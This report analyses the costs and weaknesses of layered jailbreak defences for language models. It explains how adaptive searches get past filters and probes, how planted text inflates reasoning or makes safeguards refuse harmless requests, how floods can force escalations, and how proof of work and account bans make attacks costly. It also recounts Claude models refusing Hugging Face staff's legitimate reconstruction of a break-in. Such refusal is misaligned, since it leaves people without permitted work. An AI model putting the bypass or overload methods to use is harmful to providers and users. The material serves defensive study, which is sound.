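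"Much faster" also has a technical meaning. If the model takes t steps, the theorem usually covers filters that take up to about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the theorem covers filters that take up to about a million. A checker with 1% of the model's computation takes ten billion steps, so the theorem does not cover it at that value of ε. Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability", which goes well beyond what they prove. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state the result more narrowly, for filters that use substantially less computation than the model and have no access to its internals.

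A probe has access to the guarded model's activations. If the model solves a puzzle that hides a request, the result is somewhere in those activations, and the probe can read it without repeating the work. The probe would have to keep reading while the model reasons and answers, since the model may not have solved the puzzle by the end of the prompt. The probes in Google's published tests read only the prompts.

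A probe that the theorem doesn't cover can still be easy to fool. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, an early open model. It blocked none of the 300 prompts that an automated search had tuned to get past it. The search could test every candidate against the probe and, like AutoDAN, relied on word probabilities that outsiders often can't see.

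### The separate result on output filters

A checker that reads answers can catch a harmful one even if the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even when the checker has more computing power than the model. Their proof applies to harm that takes far more computation to recognise than either the model or the checker can do. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

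This result matters less for most jailbreaks. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs an answer they can read and follow, and a checker can read it too. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The result is more worrying for advice whose consequences appear only after somebody has acted on it.

### When miss rates multiply

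In the earlier example of exponential growth, each added check multiplied the attacker's work by ten, but only because the checks failed independently. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the second one adds less. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same attacks. Then

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

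For two checks that each miss 10% of attacks, and an attacker who tries a fresh prompt each time, this gives:

| Correlation | Both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% | 53 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 27 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 16 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10 |

If each check adds 10% overhead, the second check costs the imaginary service $1,000 a day. If each attempt costs the attacker one cent, the second check raises the attacker's cost per success from 10 cents to $1 when the checks are independent, but only to 16 cents when their correlation is 0.6.

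Checks that work in completely different ways can still miss many of the same attacks, because some requests are harder to defend than others. Suppose one request in ten is hard, and each of two checks misses 82% of attacks on the hard requests and 2% of attacks on the rest. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if the checks fail independently within each group, 6.8% of attacks get past both, almost all of them on hard requests.

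Two checks wrongly refuse fewer honest queries when their mistakes are correlated. If each check wrongly refuses 1% of honest queries, together they refuse almost 2% if their mistakes are independent, but 1% if they refuse the same queries.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, found correlated failures between AI judges from different companies. It cites earlier work in software engineering by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently.

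### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured these correlations for seven safeguards. Two were filters for unusual text, two were probes, and one was a checker model with 8 billion parameters. The others were a system prompt that encouraged refusals and a vote over four altered copies. An automated search tuned prompts against each safeguard separately, then against combinations, using 100 harmful requests and repeating every test three times. The results on Vicuna were:

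| Safeguards | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Checker model alone | 3.0% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 83% |

The checker provided nearly all of the protection. Adding the other six safeguards stopped seven more harmful requests per thousand, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. Those harmless requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so a provider would see fewer refusals in ordinary traffic. But if 1% of the imaginary service's million daily queries were like them, using all seven safeguards instead of the checker alone would wrongly refuse another 5,700 queries a day. At 50 cents per wrongful refusal, that would cost $2,850 a day, not counting any extra computation.

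Apart from the checker, the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.49 to 0.65. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards, the two runs correlated at 0.62. The safeguards' failures therefore overlapped no more than those of the unprotected model across repeated attacks. Differences in how easily requests succeeded against the unprotected model explained 71% of the shared failure under one method of calculation and 83% under another. On Llama 2, which refuses far more readily, they explained only 34%.

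These correlations can't go into the formula for two checks, because the search used different prompts against each safeguard. So Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same 800 attack prompts through all seven safeguards. The checker blocked 786. One text filter and one probe blocked none, while the other filter blocked 7 and the other probe blocked 30. The two that blocked none missed exactly the same prompts, so their misses are perfectly correlated even though their designs differ.

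Testing safeguards one at a time also made the combination look better than it was. Without the checker, 47% of requests got past all six remaining safeguards when the search attacked each one separately, but 57% got past the six combined. Multiplying the six individual success rates predicts only 14%, partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. Combining all seven safeguards also caused more refusals of harmless requests than expected, including 23 out of 100 that no safeguard refused alone.

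The results of a different attack support layers more strongly. A second model rewrote the prompt after reading the target's answers, trying about 24 candidates per request instead of 720. This attack succeeded on 22% of requests to the unprotected model and 19% with the checker, so the best safeguard against the first attack hardly helped. The system prompt had made no difference to the first attack, but it cut the success rate of this one to 7%. The comparison is rough because searches against a safeguard started from prompts found for the unprotected model. Still, a provider that knew only the first set of results would have kept the checker and dropped the system prompt.

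### CASCADE and well-chosen combinations

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, reach a more favourable conclusion about layers. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, selected five attacks that worked well on undefended models, and discarded defences that did too much damage to ordinary answers. They then tested combinations on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and recommended three:

| Combination | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Size of added models | Added delay |
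|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion parameters | none |
| Two on prompts, two on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Two on prompts, a safety reminder, three on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |

The same combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations also blocked 7% to 8% of harmless prompts that sound risky, compared with 1.2% for the smallest.

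Their results also allow a rough test of independence. If a checker cuts attack success by 67%, then 33% of the original success remains, and independent checkers should multiply these remainders:

| Checkers | Remaining success if independent | Remaining success in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on answers | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Those two plus two more, on answers | 2.7% | 12.4% |
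| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, on prompts | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Two on prompts, then two on answers | 2.9% | 5.4% |

Treating the numbers as miss rates gives a correlation of about 0.3 for the two answer checkers and about 0.2 for the last two rows. These estimates are rough because the numbers are averages over five attacks and two models. The third and fourth answer checkers added 16 billion parameters but lowered the remaining attack success only from 16.3% to 12.4%. Checking both prompts and answers worked better. Prompt Guard 2 was especially effective for its size, cutting attack success by 54% on its own with only 86 million parameters.

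### Why the two studies disagree

Luo and Han chose their attacks using undefended models and did not tune them to the defences, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's search adapted to each safeguard and then to the whole stack. Luo and Han acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target particular defences, but explain that selecting for such attacks would have introduced its own bias and that testing every attack on every defence would have taken too many resources.

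The studies also used different safeguards. Luo and Han's best combinations consist mostly of full checker models, picked for their strong performance. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead chose their stack in advance, with one checker model and several much weaker parts. The studies largely agree about the weaker parts. Luo and Han found that methods which only add text to the prompt cut attack success by between 2% and 31%, far less than most checkers did.

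An average over five attacks also doesn't account for an attacker who can choose whichever works best. CASCADE is therefore good evidence that several checkers stop more existing attacks than one does, but weaker evidence about attackers who know which defenses they face.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much adapting to a checker can help an attacker. They ran TAP, the attack in which a second model revises the prompt, against Mistral 7B with OpenAI's moderation filter in place. Ordinary TAP succeeded on 28.4% of requests. A version that kept searching until the answer also passed the filter succeeded on 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter.

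The adapted attack took 68% more rounds of search per request, which Xin and colleagues present as evidence that filters make jailbreaking take more compute. Dividing average rounds by success rate gives about 2.1 rounds per success with no filter, 7.1 for the ordinary attack against the filter and 3.9 for the adapted one. Testing only the ordinary attack would therefore overstate the filter's effect, because the filter more than triples the rounds per success for that attack but less than doubles them for an attacker who adapts.

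### What defences do to ordinary use

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared the side effects of 11 defences on six small open models. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 (8B):

| Defence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Seconds per request | Ordinary requests refused | School maths score | Health exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 | 1.6% | 81% | 53% |
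| Filter for unusual text | 77 | 544 | 13.4 | 42.9% | 81% | 53% |
| Llama Guard | 789 | 502 | 12.4 | 2.8% | 81% | 15% |
| Self-Defend | 214 | 532 | 13.5 | 4.4% | 81% | 14% |
| Intention Analysis | 579 | 634 | 16.4 | 9.1% | 62% | 18% |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 | 1.6% | 55% | 51% |

Self-Defend and Intention Analysis both have a model check the request for harmful intent before answering it. SmoothLLM, which votes over responses to altered copies of the request, used about six times as much time and energy as the undefended model.

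Llama Guard more than doubled the total number of tokens but hardly changed the time or energy. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter checker that processed the extra tokens would add about 126% to the compute. Time and energy may have hardly changed because models process input tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating tokens one by one, or because the measurements left out the checker's own work.

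With Llama Guard, the health exam score fell sharply, even though the checker refused very few ordinary requests. It may treat medical answers as risky, which would do little harm on a coding service but a great deal on one for doctors. Self-Defend had a similar problem with health questions. It also refused 67.7% of ordinary requests on Mistral, but only 4.4% on Llama.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues say simple filters, like the one for unusual text, are often the safest default for general assistants because they add little computation and preserve exam scores. That is hard to reconcile with the filter's refusal of 43% of ordinary requests. The refusal rate probably depends heavily on the threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a similar filter to block about 1% of general instructions, and it blocked none of their 100 harmless requests. It stopped every attack that used a fixed string of odd text,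 but none written in fluent prose.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested safety with plainly worded requests, so the table does not show which defence stops the most jailbreaks. In those tests, Self-Defend cut the share of unsafe requests that Llama answered from 7.5% to 1.5%, while SmoothLLM cut it only to 7.0%. SmoothLLM's alterations are meant to disrupt disguises, and these requests were not disguised.

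Xin and colleagues found similarly large differences in cost among checkers. Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds per conversation and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless prompts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a checker, took 7.2 seconds, cost almost one cent and wrongly flagged 14%. Checking everything with o3 would nearly double the imaginary service's computing bill, since each answer costs one cent.

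They also report that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak they tested. One of the filters with the highest detection rates, an earlier version of Prompt Guard, also flagged all of the harmless prompts.

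## Attacks that run up the defender's bill

In the cost model, attack traffic hardly changed the defender's bill, because an attack query used about as much of the provider's compute as a legitimate one. This changes when a defence uses more compute on inputs that look difficult or suspicious. An attacker who can produce such inputs with little compute can raise the bill, slow the service or get legitimate users refused, without obtaining a forbidden answer. An attack that keeps legitimate users from using a service is called denial of service.

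### Making a model reason for longer

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid unrelated puzzles in material that a model reads while answering a user's question, such as a web page. The model worked on the puzzle and then answered the question as usual, so the user saw nothing wrong. o1's reasoning grew 13-fold on one set of factual questions, from 570 tokens to 7,150, and 46-fold on another, from 160 to 7,440. The multiples differ mainly because the second set normally needed so little reasoning. The attack added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, and the extra cost depends on that number.

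Newer models did no better under the same attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900, which costs about 20 cents each time Fable 5 reads such a page, at its price of $50 per million output tokens. Coding agents still wrote code that passed every test, but they also reasoned more, up to 2.8 times as much in Anthropic's Claude Code, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode, an open-source agent running Kimi K2.6.

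These attacks target the model that answers, not a safeguard. But when a provider allows long reasoning so that its model can examine suspicious requests, attackers can also make the model do more useless reasoning.

### Checkers that reason before they decide

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tested checker models that write out an analysis before each verdict. AI agents often use such a checker to review every action before they take it. Older slowdown methods lengthened the analysis by at most 20%, because the checker inspected planted puzzles instead of solving them. Text that resembled the checker's own safety analysis made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long across eight models, although the researchers had prepared the text on only one of them.

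Here too, the model with the largest relative increase in length did not produce the longest output. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 77,000 characters, 63 times its normal length, while Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 520,000, only 26 times its normal length.

In a simulated system of several agents, the slowest check took 12 minutes instead of about 5 seconds. On average, checks on the same kind of message took eight times as long as normal. When the agents shared one checker, a single planted document made the other agents wait about two minutes and cut throughput by 23%.

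After an initial search, each new version of the planted text cost the attacker 7 cents to produce. In a test with a coding agent, a planted file raised the average reasoning per check from 84 tokens to about 2,200. At that rate, a job with 15 checks would use about 31,000 extra tokens, which would cost the defender 31 cents at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. The defender would pay that again for every such job that reads the file, while the attacker pays the 7 cents only once.

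A checker that only outputs a score, like Anthropic's probes and classifiers, is much less exposed because its computation depends on how much text it reads. Zhou and colleagues got an 18-fold increase from a checker trained to give short verdicts, but only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an outsider could not do. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reasons before it decides, so it is the vulnerable kind, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

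### Making a safeguard refuse harmless requests

An attacker can also make a safeguard block harmless requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short texts that make a safeguard classify any request containing them as unsafe. About 30 characters were enough to block over 97% of harmless requests on Llama Guard 3. The attacker has to get this text into other users' prompts, for example by tampering with a template that the users' software adds to each request.

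The search worked best when the attacker had the checker's parameters, which are public for Llama Guard. Without them, the attack blocked about 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3 but less than 16% on GPT-4o. Texts prepared on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests on GPT-4o. GPT-4o does not write out reasoning before it answers, so reasoning probably does not explain its resistance, although Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that it does.

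Defending against these texts can make the checker much less accurate. The attack still worked at least 40% of the time against both defenses tested, one of which was random alteration of the kind SmoothLLM uses. Both defenses also cut the share of harmful requests the checker caught to below 30% and raised false refusals above 10%.

Attackers can reach other people's requests more easily through images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made invisible changes to harmless pictures, which an attacker could post online for others to download and use. Checkers rejected between 78% and 84% of requests containing these pictures, whatever the user asked. This attack also required access to the checker's parameters. Extending a checker to more kinds of input may add to the problem, since *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) notes that wider coverage means refusing more honest traffic.

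In the one reported incident of this general kind, somebody left a piece of text on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent built on Claude in March 2026. The text made Claude stop whenever it read it, and Anthropic had published it so that developers could test how their software handles refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), the agent's own account, reports that every scheduled run that fetched the page failed and that finding the cause took twelve hours. The security researcher Nick Frichette explains that one such text can disable a whole conversation, because the model rereads it at every turn until the software removes it. Anthropic has since changed this behaviour, according to *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*. The text triggered a built-in test feature rather than fooling a classifier, but the effect on the user was the same.

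False refusals can do serious damage even when nobody causes them deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked Claude models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, as Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* recounts. The staff had to set up an open model on their own hardware. An attacker who could reliably trigger such refusals would have good reason to do so during a break-in.

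### Forcing escalation in a cascade

In the trial that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran on real traffic, Anthropic's probe escalated only 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which accounts for nearly all the cost of checking. If the escalation rate rose to 100%, the cost would rise by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.055 ≈ 18.

On the hypothetical service with a million queries a day, the newer system's checking bill would rise from an average of $84 a day to about $1,500 in the worst case, and its overhead from under 1% to 15%. The bill for Anthropic's earlier cascade would only triple, because its first stage already used so much computation, but it would rise from $667 to about $2,050. The newer system is therefore cheaper even in the worst case.

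To raise the bill eighteenfold through a flood of suspicious queries alone, an attacker would need to add 945,000 queries a day to the 55,000 exchanges that honest users already send to the second stage. Answering the attacker's queries at one cent each would cost the provider $9,450, several times as much as checking them. Most of the added expense would therefore come from answering queries, as it would in an ordinary flood.

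Capacity is a more serious problem. If the probe escalated all of them, 55,000 extra queries, or 5.5% more traffic, would double the load on the second stage. A provider with enough chips for twice the usual load would then have none to spare. The queries don't have to be jailbreaks, because a topic filter like OpenAI's can escalate an ordinary biology question.

Nobody seems to have published a test of such a flood against a safety cascade, or reported one against a real service. The nearest measurements come from cascades that save money by trying a cheap model first and passing hard questions to a better one. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) made these cascades escalate more often by adding text to questions, which raised token costs by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. The less often a cascade normally escalates, the more such an attack can raise its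 costs. One of their cascades cost 10.4 units per query on average, and running both its models every time would cost 25.7, so full escalation could add only about 148%.

The largest increases came when the attacker knew the cascade's internal details. Sun and colleagues also reused their added text on unfamiliar cascades, but the main tests there aimed to make answers worse, and costs fell. *RerouteGuard* (2026) gives stronger evidence that attackers with partial knowledge can raise costs. It studied routers, which choose a model before any model answers. Attacks on two of the four routers forced the choice of the expensive model close to 90% of the time.

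A provider can remove this weakness by applying the full defence to every query. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a defence that originally protected only the prompts a classifier flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and these led to 73% of the successful attacks, so the designers removed the classifier. An attacker can no longer avoid the protection with prompts that look harmless, or raise its cost with prompts that look suspicious. But on the imaginary service, sending everything to Anthropic's second stage would cost the worst-case $1,500 every day. If cost is the only concern, keeping the cascade and some spare capacity makes more sense.

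### Caps, account limits and charges

The simplest protection against slowdowns is a cap on reasoning tokens. If a check normally takes 500 tokens and the cap is 2,000, no input can make it take more than four times the usual amount. But some honest cases need more than 2,000 tokens, and a checker that reaches the cap may not have produced a verdict.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues suggest setting the answering model's amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, so that hidden text cannot increase it. A simple question about a difficult document might then get too little reasoning. Using another model to remove irrelevant material from the document beforehand stopped the puzzles written to fit their surroundings, but it also cut accuracy by about half. Three existing detectors for malicious prompts caught none of the attacks.

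Per-account limits help against floods of queries. If the hypothetical $20 plan allows 1,000 messages a day, an attacker needs 55 accounts, at $1,100 a month, to send 55,000 queries a day. If the provider also limits each account to 50 escalated exchanges a day, the attacker needs 1,100 accounts, at $22,000 a month, to have all 55,000 escalated. The second limit would hardly affect most customers, but a chemist whose ordinary work looks suspicious could reach it by midday.

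A well-funded attacker can get around both limits by opening many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges. An attacker trying to overload Claude with that many accounts could force 1.2 million escalations a day, even under the stricter limit.

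Charging by the token makes it expensive to flood a model with requests, but it doesn't deter an attacker who plants text on a web page, because the bill goes to the honest customer whose model reads the page. That customer often can't see the reasoning they are paying for. Under a flat subscription, the company running the application pays instead. Account limits don't stop this attack either, because the extra work comes from honest accounts.

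### When a check cannot finish

Caps and overloads both leave some checks without a verdict, so the provider has to decide in advance what happens to them. Letting the query through favours availability, and blocking it favours safety. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on an agent doing ten shopping tasks, with a checker reviewing each action:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checker tokens per task |
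|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 31,203 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 2,409 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 5,644 |

The time limit removed most of the extra computation, whether unfinished checks counted as approval or refusal. With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could easily be chance, but the individual actions show the risk of each policy. Counting unfinished checks as approval let the agent submit a payment that the checker had not reviewed, while counting them as refusal blocked 34 of 55 actions.

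Suppose a flood overwhelms the second stage of the imaginary service. If the provider blocks everything the probe finds suspicious, it refuses 55,000 honest queries a day instead of about 500. At 50 cents per refusal, that costs $27,500 a day, far more than the extra computation would have cost. If the provider allows those queries, it loses nothing on refusals, but anyone with a jailbreak that gets past the model's own training can use it while the flood lasts, and an attacker could start the flood for that purpose.

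A provider could also send unchecked queries to a less capable model. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic already does something similar, sending requests that its safeguards flag on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and notifying the user. Honest users would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and attackers would get less help. For subjects where even the weaker model could do serious harm, such as biological weapons, blocking is safer, and the provider should plan for the refusals.

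## Making each attempt expensive: proof of work, prices and account records

Account limits slow down a flood of queries and increase the resources needed to search for a jailbreak. Any other measure that makes the sender use up computation, money or accounts on each attempt has the second effect too. Opponents of junk email worked through this idea in the 1990s and 2000s. Their main difficulty was that a requirement demanding enough to stop spammers also hurt honest senders.

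### A puzzle for every email

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first do a small computation to show that they think the message is worth receiving. Such schemes are called proof of work. The best known is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently.

Hashcash uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and a number of its own, and keeps changing that number until the hash starts with k binary zeros. This takes an average of 2^k tries, while the recipient can check the answer with a single hash. Including the address and the time stops a spammer from using one solution for many messages.

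If each puzzle takes ten seconds, someone who sends ten emails a day needs less than two minutes of computing a day, while a spammer who sends a million emails needs about 116 days.

### How much work would stop a spammer

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that people sent 25 billion legitimate and 47 billion spam emails a day. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding those to mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt.

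A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day for hardware, electricity and an internet connection, and the spammer would want to earn another $1 from it. The number of emails it has to send each day is therefore

emails needed = (running costs + wages) ÷ price per email,

and a puzzle that takes longer than 86,400 seconds (one day) divided by that number makes the business unprofitable.

Advertisers paid spammers about 0.005 cents per email. At that price the computer has to send 40,000 emails a day, which a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds per email would prevent. But if puzzles made spam scarcer, the price might return to the 0.1 cents that spammers used to charge. About 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale, so advertisers would then pay $33 per sale, which some could afford because a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents per email, the computer would have to send only 2,000 emails a day, so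 the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

A limit of 2,000 emails a day is 33 times what the average computer sent. But spammers would buy fast computers, and some machines solved even the fairest puzzles four times as fast as others. A puzzle hard enough to hold fast machines to 2,000 emails a day would limit honest users of slow machines to only about eight times the average.

Spammers also had computers they didn't pay for. At one large British internet provider, a virus called MyDoom had infected one customer in 85, which would mean about three million infected computers worldwide. These could solve puzzles in the background without their owners noticing. If spammers controlled a million computers, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took 346 seconds, which would limit each computer to 250 emails a day. The average legitimate user's computer would then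 need almost six hours a day to send its 60 emails.

Some customers also send far more email than the average. Laurie and Clayton looked at a day's email from about 50,000 of the provider's customers. Most sent fewer than 60, but 1.56% sent more than four times that number, and 0.62% sent more than eight times. Some of these customers ran exempt mailing lists, but others were businesses whose email would no longer get through.

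Hourly limits would affect more people than daily limits, because many switched on their computers only shortly before sending. The 2,000-a-day limit allows 83 emails an hour and the 250-a-day limit about 11. Laurie and Clayton report that these hourly limits would inconvenience "13% or 5%" of legitimate users, but they seem to have swapped the two percentages, since the stricter limit must affect more people.

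### What Laurie and Clayton revised

These figures come from the revised version of September 2004. Laurie and Clayton's first version, from May, used older estimates of email traffic and left out the cost of the internet connection. It estimated that the average computer sent 75 legitimate emails a day and put the spammer's limit at 1,750, which meant a puzzle of about 50 seconds. The puzzle needed against hijacked computers was 346 seconds in both versions.

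The first version also said advertisers could afford 0.1 cents per email if they made $4.35 on each sale, but by its own figures they would have needed about $43. The revision credits a reader with spotting an "arithmetic howler", which may be this error. The correction weakens the argument that prices could rise, because fewer products earn $43 per sale than $4.35. Some products advertised by spam did earn more than that, however.

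The revision made a larger change to the conclusion. The first version said that proof of work "will not be a solution to the problem of spam", but the revision rejects only the simple scheme in which every email carries a puzzle. Back had objected that the paper ignored systems that require a puzzle only when someone writes to a person for the first time. In *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Laurie (2004) accepted that such systems might change the calculation but said they would add many complications.

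### A price that depends on reputation

Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that the puzzle doesn't have to be equally hard for everyone. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu describes a version that gives a hard puzzle to new senders and to senders recently caught spamming. Senders who then send only legitimate email soon get an easy puzzle, but a single detected spam email brings the hard one back for a while. It was reasonable to suspect new senders because, according to a security company's figures, 30% of email came from addresses it had not seen before, and more than 95% of that email was malicious.

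Liu simulated this scheme with a filter that detected 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. Spammers needed an average of 349 seconds per email, close to the time Laurie and Clayton had said would stop them, while legitimate senders needed 52 seconds. A legitimate sender's computer would therefore take 52 minutes a day to send 60 emails, which is tolerable if the work runs in the background. The scheme also worked in simulation when trusted senders had no puzzle and everyone else had to solve one that took more than 400 seconds.

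This result depends mostly on the filter. If providers deleted everything it flagged, the remaining spam would equal about 1.9% of the volume of legitimate email, already close to Laurie and Clayton's target of 1%. The puzzle makes the filter's mistakes less harmful, because a wrongly flagged sender can still get an email through by doing more work.

Reputation also does not fully solve the problem of hijacked computers. A spammer who takes over a trusted sender's machine gets that sender's easy puzzles until the filter catches the first spam email. The scheme therefore depends on quick detection, which Liu assumed would take only minutes.

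*Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* (Camp and Liu, 2007) extended the argument to payments, refundable bonds and tests that are easy for people but hard for machines. All of these make each attempt require more money or effort, and language model providers can use them too.

### Puzzles against web crawlers

Proof of work has been tested in practice on a large scale since January 2025, when the developer Xe Iaso released Anubis. This free program gives website visitors a puzzle like Hashcash's to keep out crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Many open-source software projects adopted it after crawlers overloaded their sites.

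Anubis worked at first because most crawlers couldn't run the JavaScript needed to solve its puzzles, as Iaso explained in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*. The amount of computation the puzzles required wasn't what stopped them. Anubis lets through any crawler that solves the puzzle. By August 2025, after Anubis had kept crawlers out for months, the code-hosting site Codeberg was reporting that many could now solve the puzzles.

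Crawlers that can solve the puzzles need almost no compute to do so. The programmer Farid Zakaria (2026), who calls Anubis a "regressive tax" on people, estimates that its usual puzzle takes about 65,000 hashes. A program written for speed finishes in 1.3 milliseconds, so a crawler could solve puzzles for a million websites in about 22 minutes. The code in a visitor's browser takes 130 milliseconds, and the visitor waits between one and five seconds in all.

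Laurie and Clayton worried about a fourfold difference in speed, but here the crawler is about a hundred times faster than the browser. A puzzle that took the crawler 43 seconds would take the browser 72 minutes. Iaso has announced a new puzzle limited by memory rather than processor speed, which should narrow the gap.

Anubis has also moved towards Liu and Camp's idea. Its release notes, *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, describe a system that gives each visitor a suspicion score. Sites can let visitors with low scores straight in, give slightly suspicious ones a light challenge and save the puzzle for the rest. Each copy of Anubis has no long-term memory of its own, so Techaro's paid database, *Thoth IP Reputation Service*, supplies information about visitors' networks. In *Anubis*, the developer rubenwardy (2026) explains how to get a similar result for free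 by distrusting the data centres that most of the crawlers came from.

This experience supports Laurie and Clayton's view that giving everyone a puzzle burdens honest people more than a determined opponent. It only partly supports Liu and Camp's view, because scoring visitors spares most honest ones, but a crawler that gets the puzzle still needs only about a millisecond to solve it. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Anubis's documentation describes the limits of proof of work, which is better used alongside stronger methods such as identifying the visitor's software.

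### What a puzzle would add to a jailbreak search

A spammer makes a tiny profit on each email and has to send millions, so a small charge per email can make spamming unprofitable. A jailbreaker may need only one success, but an automated search can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find it. While searching, the jailbreaker is about as vulnerable to a charge per attempt as a spammer is to a charge per email.

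AISI's search against the classifier that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $330 and used 660,000 queries. If each query had required a 43-second puzzle, the search would have needed another 330 days of computing. At Laurie and Clayton's $1 per computer per day, that would add $330, only doubling the cost. The usual Anubis puzzle would add 14 minutes of computing in total.

Honest customers would bear far more of the burden. On the imaginary service with a million queries a day, they would together wait 12,000 hours and use $500 worth of computing every day. A 43-second delay also would not stop somebody who already has a universal jailbreak and wants to ask ten questions.

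Charging money instead of requiring a puzzle would at least avoid wasting computation. A one-cent fee on every query would add $6,600 to the cost of AISI's search, but honest customers would pay an extra $10,000 a day. A uniform fee therefore has the same problem as a uniform puzzle, and as with email, the solution is to charge suspicious senders more.

### How many flags a search leaves

Providers can do this because a failed jailbreak attempt often leaves a flag, a record that a safeguard judged the exchange harmful. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's search caused many flags. The search could not have avoided them, because all it learned from each query was whether the classifier flagged it.

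If a provider bans an account after a certain number of flags, the attacker has to keep buying new ones:

added cost = queries × share flagged × price of an account ÷ flags allowed per account.

Davies and colleagues don't give the number of flags, so suppose that half the queries cause one and that each new account costs $20, the price of the imaginary service's monthly plan. The table adds two shorter searches for comparison, with query counts calculated from FAR.AI's prices and Gray Swan's success rates.

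| Search | Queries | Flags | Ban after 10 flags | Ban after 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, against Anthropic's classifier | 660,000 | 330,000 | 33,000 accounts, $660,000 | 3,300 accounts, $66,000 |
| AISI, against OpenAI's classifier | 800,000 | 400,000 | 40,000 accounts, $800,000 | 4,000 accounts, $80,000 |
| Universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical weapons | 2,400 | 1,200 | 120 accounts, $2,400 | 12 accounts, $240 |
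| One answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons | 71 | 35 | 4 accounts, $80 | 1 account, $20 |

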